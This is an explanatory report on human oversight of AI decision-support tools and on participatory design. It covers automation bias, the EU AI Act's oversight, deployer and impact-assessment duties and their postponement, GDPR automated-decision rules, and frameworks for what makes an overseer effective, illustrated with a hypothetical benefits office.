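# Human oversight and participatory design as requirements for AI systems, and what research funding could do to strengthen them

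## What are human oversight and participatory design, and why are both asked for?

Human oversight means assigning people to monitor an AI system in use and intervene to reduce harm. Participatory design means that the people who will use a system, or whose lives its outputs will affect, share in decisions about it as it is built. Lawmakers and the writers of professional guidelines now ask for both, mostly where software advises on decisions about people, such as diagnoses, welfare payments, job applications and reports of child neglect. Engineers and psychologists spent decades studying how people supervise machines in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. Participatory design developed separately, out of Scandinavian trade union projects in the 1970s.

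### The basic terms

Many of the AI systems at issue provide *decision support*, which means they give a score, a recommendation or a draft to a person who makes the decision. For instance, a hospital tool might highlight suspect regions on a head scan and give a probability of bleeding, but leave the diagnosis to the radiologist.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when risks call for it. Because oversight is deliberate, someone has to give a named person the job, along with training and a place in the organisation. A colleague who happens to notice a mistake is not doing oversight in this sense. Under this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person present is not enough.

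An *overseer* is a person who has that job, and may be someone other than the system's user. In the head-scan example, Gaube and colleagues identify the user as the radiologist who reads the scan with the tool's help, and the overseers as a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who checks whether the tool's performance is slipping. In smaller organisations one person often has to do both jobs.

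*Intervention* is any action that changes what follows from an output. An overseer can correct the output, pass the case to someone senior, stop the system, or have its developers retrain or redesign it. An *override* is one kind of intervention, a decision that departs from the system's recommendation in a single case. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. For example, a person might follow an output after reading a payslip that contradicts it, or without opening the payslip at all.

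A hypothetical benefits office receives 1,000 applications a month. A tool marks each one as sound or suspect, and a caseworker then decides how to handle it. The tool gets 50 of the 1,000 wrong, marking some honest applicants as suspect and some faulty applications as sound, and nobody knows in advance which 50 they are. If the caseworker agrees with every mark, they will be right 950 times but add nothing. If they reverse 50 marks at random, they will, on average, fix two or three errors and create more than 45 new ones. The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of the caseworker's usefulness, which depends on whether the marks they override were wrong.

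### Three ways of putting a person in the process

People use "human oversight" to mean quite different arrangements. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a 2025 research seminar talk in which Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a legal scholar at TU Dresden, distinguished several of them. Three are worth distinguishing here because each catches different errors.

A person can approve every output before it takes effect, an arrangement often called "human in the loop". In the benefits office, a caseworker would confirm or reverse each of the 1,000 marks. Someone would therefore look at every error, though perhaps for only a minute or two.

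A person can instead monitor the system as it runs, with the power to step in ("human on the loop"). A supervisor might check a sample of files and watch the monthly totals, and could suspend the tool. The supervisor would miss most of the 50 errors but might notice a pattern that isn't visible in any single file, such as a "suspect" mark on nearly every self-employed applicant.

Or a person can review a decision after someone complains. The great advantage is that the reviewer hears the applicant's own account. But the review starts only after the harm, and only for people who know how to complain and have the energy to. An applicant whom the office paid by mistake has no reason to complain, so the reviewer will hardly ever see errors of that kind.

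The EU's AI Act uses "oversight" for only part of this range: work done while the system is in use, by someone who can intervene. Review after a complaint is therefore a borderline case, even though it may be the only one of these arrangements the applicant ever encounters.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, draws on research into public attitudes to give several reasons why people want a human involved. They expect a human to catch mistakes and to take individual circumstances into account. They also think they could ask a human for an explanation, perhaps change the human's mind, and hold someone responsible afterwards. A person can meet some of these expectations and not others. For example, a caseworker may be poor at spotting the tool's errors and still be very good at hearing an applicant out. But all of the expectations fail if the person has no authority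 to change the result. Gaube and colleagues regard this as the most serious way for oversight to go wrong: the organisation makes someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, and everyone else believes that a human is in control.

### Why supervising a machine is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on process plants and flight decks by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why authority alone would not be enough. It began with the designer's view of the human operator as unreliable and inefficient. A designer who thinks this way automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, often with little support. The operator typically still has to check that the automatic system is working properly and take over, or call someone who can,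 when it is not.

Operators become less able to take over from a machine because skills fade without use. A formerly experienced operator who has spent months watching a machine may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. An operator who has to step in suddenly also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Operators of automated plants are called on to step in when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of operators would be less prepared, because the people monitoring automated plants in 1983 relied on their experience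 of running them by hand, which their successors would never have.

Monitoring is also hard to sustain. Bainbridge cited studies of vigilance going back to 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can replace this constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

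Bainbridge's most fundamental point is that the operator has "an impossible task", which is to check the work of a computer that was installed because it does the job better. Where designers can specify a decision fully, the computer will weigh more factors, faster, than the operator can follow, so the operator can only judge at a more general level whether the result looks acceptable. And if the organisation brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's view should prevail when the two disagree.

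Only part of this seems to carry over to an office. The paper relies on other people's studies rather than an experiment of its own, and the machines it discusses control continuous processes. The half-hour limit probably does not transfer as it stands, because it applies to watching a screen where nothing happens, while a caseworker handles files all day and one mark in twenty is wrong. The argument about skill seems to transfer well. A caseworker who has spent two years confirming marks gets little practice at assessing an application from scratch, and a new recruit may never have had any.

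Bainbridge's "impossible task" is easier in the benefits office when the caseworker has information that the tool lacks, such as a phone call from the applicant or a letter explaining that an employer issued the wrong form. The tool can be better on average and still be wrong about that applicant, for a reason the caseworker can see. When the caseworker has only the data that went into the tool, the problem Bainbridge described remains.

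She suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She rejected the popular idea of artificially raising the rate of computer failures to give operators something to notice, because they would then stop trusting the system. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training their operators. Four decades later, participants in the seminar that Langer and colleagues organised discussed attention, workload, training and automation bias in the oversight of AI, and described the subject as "old human factors wine in a new bottle".

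### How participatory design began

The operators Bainbridge described had to do whatever tasks the designers left to them. In the 1970s, Scandinavian trade unions were trying to get involved earlier, while design decisions were still being made.

In 1970, the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union resolved to study computer technology from the workers' side. Nygaard and Bergo (1975), in *The Trade Unions*, described the resulting project, which ran from 1971 to 1973, as the first major research project in Norway that a trade union had conducted without the employers. Kristen Nygaard was already well known as a co-developer of SIMULA, the first object-oriented programming language. He went on to work with union leaders and members to create a national agreement specifying the unions' rights to take part in decisions about new workplace technology (Kuhn and Winograd, 1996, *Participatory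 Design*). The project also produced textbooks and training courses so that union members could understand what they were negotiating about.

Similar projects followed in neighbouring countries. According to *User Participation* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1994), the Swedish DEMOS project (1975–79) started from the view that workers and employers have a basic conflict of interest, and proposed a model for negotiating over computers. The Danish DUE project (1977–80) aimed to build the unions' own expertise. The projects gave workers more influence, but a union could bargain hard over which system to buy and still find that every vendor was selling much the same thing.

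UTOPIA, which started in 1981, was an attempt to design an alternative. Researchers from Sweden and Denmark worked with members of the Nordic graphic workers' unions on tools for newspaper page layout and image processing. Their first formal system descriptions were too abstract for the two sides to discuss, so they built mock-ups with wooden mice, a cardboard laser printer, paper menus and slides of possible screens. The graphic workers could then show what they needed by laying out a page with these, without first having to put their craft into words. A few newspapers tested a pilot system, but the manufacturer ran short of capital before it had a finished product. *Co-operative Design*, a 2000 retrospective by Bødker, Ehn and colleagues who had worked on the project, concluded that the method and what the union members had learned were more valuable than the pilot tool. It also acknowledged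 that, beyond UTOPIA, the early 1980s had brought new laws and agreements and a better understanding of the technology among unions, but the work itself "did not really become more 'rewarding'".

These projects rested on two claims that are easily confused. The first is that people who do a job know things about it that a system's designers do not, so a system built without that knowledge will fit the work badly. The second is that people have a right to a say in decisions that are likely to change their working lives. Bjerknes and Bratteteig trace both claims to a 1977 list of reasons for user participation, which also included a more managerial reason, that people who take part form realistic expectations and resist change less.

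The two claims have different practical consequences. If workers should be involved only for their knowledge, a developer can interview ten caseworkers, take notes and keep every decision. If workers have a right to a say, interviews are not enough, and the right holds even where participation does not improve the software. The claim about knowledge can turn out to be false in a given case, but no measurement of the finished system could refute the claim about rights. One can still ask whether a particular process honoured that right.

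The right to a say also raises the question of who gets one. Bjerknes and Bratteteig criticised UTOPIA for serving one union's members at the expense of others in the same workplace, including the women who typed up journalists' text, whose jobs the new technology also threatened. The problem grows when a system makes recommendations about the public. The early projects mainly concerned organised workers, whereas applicants for benefits have no union to represent them. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) extends the old principle beyond a system's users to those who "live with its consequences", so that it covers applicants as well as caseworkers.

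### Where the two requirements meet

Oversight happens while a system is in use, after designers have already made many of the choices that determine whether oversight can work. Bainbridge argued that if an operator has to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them using methods and at a pace the operator can follow, even if that makes it less technically efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace it back to the point where the disagreement starts. The designer has to meet this requirement, and training the operator cannot substitute for it.

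The benefits office faces similar choices. Its tool could show only the word "suspect", or it could also show that the declared income does not match the tax record. The word alone gives a caseworker nothing to question, but one who sees the mismatch and knows that seasonal workers are often paid in lump sums can tell what has probably happened. The software might let the caseworker reverse a mark with one click, or it might require a written justification for every reversal and none for agreement. It might record reversals and send them to the people who maintain the tool, or discard them. These choices determine what the caseworker can see, question or change, and someone usually makes them months before the first application arrives.

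Caseworkers are well placed to say which of these options they could work with, and applicants may know things that neither caseworkers nor developers do, such as which question on the form nearly everyone misreads. This is the practical argument for joining the two requirements. Its weak point is timing. Elmqvist and colleagues observe that most efforts at participation in AI come late, after developers have made the core decisions about a system's architecture. If the vendor has already built a tool that can only output one word, caseworkers invited to a workshop afterwards can discuss little more than how that word is displayed.

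The use of a system can also influence its design. Gaube and colleagues list retraining and redesign among the interventions, and the people who use a system every day are often the first to learn that it needs one of these. FIRE, a Norwegian project of the early 1990s described by Bjerknes and Bratteteig, started from the premise that users have as much of a stake in a system's redesign as in its original design. On that view, a caseworker who reports that the tool keeps misjudging seasonal workers is both overseeing the tool and helping to design its next version, provided that someone has to answer the report.

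An overseer's work begins once an organisation has decided to use a system. Participatory design, as Bødker and Kyng (2018) recall in *Participatory Design that Matters*, was originally about possibilities and alternatives as much as specific solutions, so participants may decide that no system is needed. Caseworkers and applicants in the benefits office might well conclude that most suspect files are merely missing a document, and that a reminder letter would do more good than an AI tool.

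## What does the law require of overseers, and of participation?

The EU's AI Act, the main European law on AI, lets the benefits office choose between an AI tool and a reminder letter. If the office chooses the tool, the Act places duties on the *provider*, which develops or markets it (here, the vendor), and on the *deployer*, which uses it (here, the office). It places almost none on the overseers. A caseworker who misses a wrong mark has not broken the Act, but the vendor may have broken it by selling a tool that nobody could check, and the office may have broken it by not training the caseworker. The Act's provisions on participation are far weaker, and some are voluntary.

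### Which systems need an overseer

The oversight rules apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system qualifies if it is part of a regulated product, as with many tools that read medical scans, or if its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. The list also covers tools that assess eligibility for public benefits, so the benefits office's tool would be high-risk.

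Under the Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, a tool can be high-risk even if it only advises and a caseworker decides. According to Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, the draft says that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", because it does not change what the system is for. Mondaq (2026) adds that the draft treats oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems. The guidelines are not binding, but in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), Jones Day expects the national authorities that enforce the Act to use them as a benchmark. Consultation closed on 23 June. The Commission plans to adopt a final version before the high-risk rules apply but has no formal timetable, according to Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* (2026).

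A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk rules if, for instance, it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment, provided that it does not profile people. The exceptions are narrow under the draft guidelines, but the provider decides for itself whether one applies. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) see a gap in the exception for systems that look for departures from past decisions and are not meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper review. A reviewer with automation bias may follow such a system anyway, and because the system is exempt, its provider has no duty to address the bias.

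### What the provider has to build

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. It must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

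Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. A caseworker would need to know more than that the tool gets one mark in twenty wrong. If it does badly on self-employed applicants, the vendor should disclose that. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias and interpret outputs correctly. If the developers trained the tool to flag any faulty file as "suspect", a caseworker who takes the word to mean probable fraud may treat an honest applicant badly even though the tool marked the file correctly.

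The remaining two abilities are powers to act. In any particular situation, an overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all. They must also be able to halt the system safely, with a stop button or similar means. An office may be able to stop the software with a click, but 1,000 applications a month will keep arriving. The halt is safe only if enough caseworkers can still assess applications by hand, so the fading skills Bainbridge described are a legal problem as well as a practical one.

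Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, it bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where it would probably matter most.

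### What the deployer has to arrange

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The article does not explain these terms, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. The benefits office could probably show "authority" with a job description that allows caseworkers to reverse marks. It is less clear whether "support" includes a lower target for a caseworker who processes fewer files because they reverse many marks.

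The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform both the provider and the authorities. These duties fall on the office as an organisation, so a caseworker who notices that the tool misjudges seasonal workers can trigger them only by telling someone with the power to suspend its use.

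### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), six days before the rules for systems on the Annex III list were due to apply. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

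The Omnibus exempted more systems from Articles 14 and 26 by postponing the start dates, though it left the articles' wording unchanged. The Act exempts existing systems until someone significantly changes their design, and the cut-off for counting as an existing system moved with the start dates. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The benefits office could therefore buy its tool in November 2027 and have until August 2030 to comply, while a private employer with an unchanged hiring tool of the same age might never have to.

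For AI in regulated products, the Commission can now limit specific requirements, including Article 14, where product law already gives at least equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. The Omnibus also softened a general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now support their staff in developing it, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary training, so this change matters more for people who use other systems. However, the Omnibus also requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26.

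One reason for the postponement was that technical standards were late. A provider that follows a *harmonised standard*, a specification from the European standards bodies that is referenced in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the matching requirement. In May 2026, Data Protection Report listed three drafts open for public comment, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management. None was about human oversight, and most of the other standards were still in preparation. A vendor designing a benefits tool then had little more than the general wording of Article 14 to work from.

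### Automation bias as a legal duty

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They found nothing in its drafting history to explain why it names only this one. They also think Article 14's duty falls partly on the wrong organisation. Psychologists attribute automation bias to tiredness, workload, training and accountability as well as to the interface. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls most of the rest, yet Article 26 does not mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles should be read together, so that "training" and "support" include whatever the deployer can do about the bias.

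Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider has not complied if it warns users that people tend to trust software too much but never checks whether the warning works. They see a considerable risk that vendors will try to meet the duty with just a line in the manual. Their interpretation seems reasonable, but courts have yet to rule on it because the duty does not yet apply.

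Enforcement would be difficult even if courts agreed. One wrong decision does not prove automation bias, since a caseworker might confirm a wrong mark for many other reasons. Proving it usually requires evidence from many decisions or an experiment, and someone has to know what the right decisions would have been.

Laux and Ruschemeier illustrate this with a hiring tool whose provider considers it fair if each minority group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. From ten men and ten women, the tool selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool fails its provider's own test. An overseer might still consider this result fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed ratios. If the overseer lets the list stand, it is hard to tell whether they deferred to the tool or used their judgement. Laux and Ruschemeier expect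 courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could, for example, check time stamps for decisions made too quickly to have involved much thought.

Laux and Ruschemeier also worry about overcorrection. A provider anxious to comply could attach a warning to every output, and caseworkers might respond by reversing marks that were right, which would harm applicants. They therefore want the harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including research on the bias towards overcorrecting. This would keep the duty up to date, but providers would have to work out how to comply while the research is unsettled.

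### How little the AI Act requires on participation

The Act does not give workers or affected people a right to take part in designing a high-risk system. Before using one at work, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers that they "will be subject to" it, but need not ask for their views. The quoted words seem to apply more clearly to a worker whom the software ranks than to a caseworker who uses it to assess someone else.

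Workers may have stronger rights outside the Act. Recital 92, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, leaves existing rights to consultation intact. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act still permits national laws and collective agreements that are more favourable to workers. A caseworker's say over the tool will therefore depend largely on national law and union agreements.

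The law requires less for applicants. The benefits office must tell them that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. If a decision then has a significant negative effect on an applicant, the applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it, a right that the Austrian regulator RTR sets out in *Deployer obligations*. Applicants can use this right only after the system has been designed and put into use.

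Applicants' best chance of having a say is the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27, which public bodies and some private deployers must complete before first using a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The office would have to describe which groups the tool is likely to affect, how it might harm them, how the office will oversee it and how people can complain, then notify the authorities of the results. It could do all of this without consulting any applicants. Recital 96 says only that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, "where appropriate", and a recital does not create a duty. The Omnibus amended Article 27 to let deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessments, but added nothing on consultation. *Proposing PaFRIA*, a preprint, offers deployers a voluntary, participatory method for doing the assessment.

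The Act mentions stakeholders' participation in the design of AI systems only in connection with voluntary codes of conduct, which vendors can ignore without breaking any rule. Under Article 95, these codes can promote such participation, and Recital 165 lists trade unions and civil society organisations among the possible stakeholders.

### Platform work: oversight with workers' representatives

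The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 shows that legislators could have gone further. It covers companies such as ride-hailing and food-delivery platforms, whose software allocates jobs, sets pay and can suspend a worker's account. At least every two years, a platform must evaluate how decisions made or supported by its automated systems affect the people working through it, and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. It must also inform and consult the representatives before introducing such systems or substantially changing their use. Larger platforms may have to pay for an expert to assist the representatives.

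Like Article 26, the directive requires overseers to have competence, training and authority. It adds protection from dismissal or discipline for doing the job, which could matter a great deal to an employee who has to tell the company that its software is wrong. A human must also make any decision to suspend or close an account.

The directive falls short of the co-operative design of the UTOPIA project, because consultation is not a veto and the evaluations examine systems already in use. As a directive, it generally binds platforms only through national law, which member states must have in place by 2 December 2026. The protection overseers get in practice will depend on those laws and on who enforces them.

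### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older European rule that already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's consent. The word "solely" gives organisations an obvious way to avoid the rule by having someone click "approve". Laux and Ruschemeier note that the GDPR does not make clear how much that person has to do, and that it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made the decision.

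The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this way out in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay loans and sold the scores to lenders. It argued that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a deployer could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. On that reasoning, a benefits office whose caseworkers confirm nearly every mark cannot avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions just because the caseworkers have the formal power to disagree. The court did not specify how much disagreement would be enough.

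The UK has since moved away from the EU's version of Article 22, replacing it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules generally allow significant automated decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no *meaningful* human involvement, so a routine click should not be enough to avoid the rules. The organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. For many decisions, the law therefore requires human involvement only after someone complains.

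In the United States, White House memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) sets minimum practices for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. These include testing before use, an impact assessment, trained operators, human oversight and a way to appeal. The memorandum also directs agencies to consult end users and the public and to use their feedback, which goes further than Recital 96. An agency that cannot follow the practices must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. However, the memorandum covers only federal agencies, and a later administration can withdraw it.

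### Do oversight rules legitimise bad tools?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are unable to perform the oversight the policies expect of them. If he is right, requiring human oversight makes a flawed tool look safe without making it safer. An agency can adopt the tool because a caseworker will check it, the vendor can say the tool only gives advice, and the caseworker gets the blame for an error they had little chance of catching.

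Green's alternative shifts the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the case through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. The benefits office, for example, would have to show that its caseworkers catch a useful share of the 50 monthly errors. If it could not, it would have to change the plan or drop the tool. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as a promising direction for policy on the AI Act too.

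The AI Act is less exposed to Green's criticism than a rule that relies on oversight alone, because it also sets requirements on data, accuracy and risk management. A provider must meet these before selling the system and, under the draft guidelines, cannot avoid them by adding a human. Article 22 of the GDPR is more exposed because human involvement can take a decision outside its prohibition, although SCHUFA makes that harder.

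Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of "effective" would bring the Act closer to what Green wants, since providers would have to check that their measures work. But Green's proposal would prevent an agency from starting without evidence, while under the Act an authority or an applicant would have to show afterwards that oversight had failed, with the difficulties of proof that Laux and Ruschemeier describe.

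Requiring agencies to prove beforehand that oversight works has drawbacks. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias might be the "gold standard", but doubt that legislators or standards bodies would require anything so expensive. Delay also does harm if caseworkers make more mistakes without the tool than with it, so a fair test would compare the two. And a test of error detection would not measure how well caseworkers listen to applicants. These are good reasons to keep the required evidence proportionate to the stakes, but they do not seem to justify letting an agency rely on oversight it has never tested.

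A modest version of Green's proposal could fit into the existing rules. Article 27 already makes the benefits office describe its oversight measures before it starts using the system, and the EU's AI Office has to produce a questionnaire for this. The AI Office could use it to ask what evidence the benefits office has that those measures work, and whom it consulted. Legislators would have to amend the Act to let an authority refuse permission when there is no such evidence.

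## What must be in place before a person can intervene?

Before the benefits office can produce evidence that its oversight works, it has to make sure its caseworkers are able to intervene. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that together make an overseer effective. The overseer must be able to change what happens (causal power), know enough to see when a change is needed (epistemic access), be able to act on their own decision (self-control) and want to reduce the risk (fitting intentions). The paper is a conceptual analysis by computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and psychologists, who did not test the conditions on working overseers. It is most useful for working out why a particular arrangement would fail.

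### Four conditions for an effective overseer

*Causal power* is the ability to affect the system or its consequences, especially the harm in question. A caseworker who can read the tool's marks but not change them lacks this power. Sterz and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-options", which look like ways of intervening but make no real difference. For example, if a caseworker reverses a "suspect" mark but the payment software still uses the original mark and freezes the money, the applicant still cannot pay the rent. How much power an overseer needs depends on the system. A factory robot might need a stop button, while the overseer of a tool that ranks university applicants might only need to be able to disregard a ranking and report the problem to the provider.

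*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would lead to. The knowledge need not be perfect, but recognising an error may not be enough. A caseworker may harm an applicant by reversing a wrong mark without knowing that this sends the application back to the start of a six-week queue, when a call to the tax office would have settled the matter in a day.

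Sterz and colleagues use *self-control* to mean that the overseer can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. This takes attention, and they give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. A caseworker on the fiftieth file of the day may also have all the power and information they need to intervene but be too tired to use them.

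An overseer with *fitting intentions* aims to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist overseer of a university admissions tool who deliberately overrides high rankings for applicants of colour. This person has power, knowledge and self-control, and uses them to cause harm. In the benefits office, a caseworker who believes that most self-employed applicants cheat might leave a "suspect" mark in place even when the file shows it is wrong.

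Oversight fails if any one condition is missing, so better training cannot make up for a disconnected override button. The conditions are a matter of degree, however, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough. The conditions also overlap. Automation bias, for instance, leaves overseers knowing less because they stop looking for contrary evidence, but it can also be a failure of self-control or a sign that their intentions have weakened. Sterz and colleagues cite the term "learned carelessness" for what happens when people relax their checks and nothing seems to go wrong. This is easy to imagine with a tool that is right 95% of the time. There is about a one-in-three chance that it marks every file in a run of 20 correctly, and if nobody tells the caseworker how their decisions turned out, the other runs will look faultless too.

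### Who monitors, and who can act

One caseworker reading files one at a time could hardly meet the four conditions for every risk the tool creates, so the framework by Gaube and colleagues spreads oversight across several people. They developed it at the 2025 seminar that Langer and colleagues organised at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science.

The framework separates a *task layer* from an *oversight layer*. In the benefits office, the task layer consists of assessing applications, the tool, the caseworkers who use it and the office's rules for using it. The oversight layer consists of reducing the tool's risks, the people assigned to do that, any software that helps them and the arrangements they work under. A caseworker who also checks the tool belongs to both. Describing the layers separately can expose a common gap, where an office has a tool, a manual and trained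 users but has given nobody time to audit the results.

People in the oversight layer work in a loop. They monitor the task layer, assess the risk, decide whether to act, and intervene if necessary. The intervention changes the task layer, so they have to monitor it again. For example, if the vendor retrains the tool to stop misjudging seasonal workers, someone needs to check whether it has started misjudging another group.

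Gaube and colleagues distinguish at least three kinds of oversight, which differ in what people monitor and what they can change. The benefits office might arrange them like this:

| Kind of oversight | Who does it | What they monitor | How they can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Caseworker | The mark on a single file | Reverse the mark before it takes effect |
| Systemic | Analyst, with the vendor | Error rates by month and by group of applicants | Have the tool retrained or the workflow changed |
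| Compliance | Legal officer | Complaints, and reports from colleagues | Require changes, or stop the tool's use |

The arrangement depends on people passing on what they find. In the framework's medical example, a radiologist who sees an AI error corrects that patient's report. The clinical lead can then suspend the tool for the type of scan affected and tell the vendor about the fault. If the radiologist tells nobody about the error, the next patient faces the same risk.

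Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task. It has three preconditions: the information must be available, the overseer must be able to detect it, and they must interpret it correctly. For example, the tool might wrongly mark a seasonal worker as suspect because of a single large payment. The caseworker needs the payslip to be in the file, not in another department's database. They then have to notice it among forty pages of documents and recognise the payment as a season's wages, not hidden income.

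Intervention requires *oversight capability* and *intervention feasibility*. Oversight capability covers the overseer's authority, skill and willingness to act, their grasp of the situation and their coordination with other overseers. Intervention feasibility means that a suitable action is available and practical, given its effort, cost and risks. An analyst may be entitled to request that the tool be retrained, but if the office's contract allows only one update a year, the request will do little for this month's applicants. The effort, cost and risks of acting are less prominent in the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues, and they probably explain many cases in which a capable and well-meaning overseer does nothing.

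Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, applicants record video answers, and software transcribes them and scores each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, particularly for non-native English speakers, and this can lower their scores. A hiring manager checks individual applicants, a technician monitors scores across groups, and a compliance officer judges whether reported problems concern fairness.

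Writing down these roles revealed a risk that responsibility would be diffused across two formally designated overseers, and Gaube and colleagues concluded that the roles and lines of accountability needed clearer definition. For example, the manager might let a doubtful score stand because the technician's dashboard ought to catch faults, while the technician, who looks mainly at averages, assumes that the manager has watched the recording. The manager also has to fill the post quickly, which could conflict with careful oversight. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict, in which a manager is supposed to prevent unfairness but also to invite only the best candidates. The manager's only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable on paper. Members of the group that designed the template filled it in for an example system, so the exercise doesn't show how common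 the problem is among employers.

### Time, targets and the cost of disagreeing

Most of these preconditions depend on how an organisation treats its overseers. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, argues this in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It advises organisations to give overseers stable contracts, fair wages, healthy hours, enough time for each review and the freedom to override the system without fear of the consequences. This advice is more concrete than the words "authority" and "support" in Article 26 of the AI Act, though it does not interpret the law.

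How much time a reviewer needs depends on the judgement involved. The EDPS notes that it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving than to decide whether they are committing an offence. Time can be especially short for the subcontracted workers who review posts for social media companies after software has flagged the posts as harmful. They may have only seconds to judge each post, and they often see graphic violence or child abuse material without any counselling.

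The benefits office could create the same problem less visibly. Suppose one caseworker has to decide all 1,000 applications in 20 working days of seven and a half hours, which leaves nine minutes per file. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, a caseworker who does every check properly will finish 30 files a day instead of the required 50, and will find one or two wrong marks on average. Their manager will see the 20 unfinished files that evening but may never hear about the wrong marks. A colleague who confirms every mark after three minutes per file will meet the target with time to spare and still be right 95% of the time.

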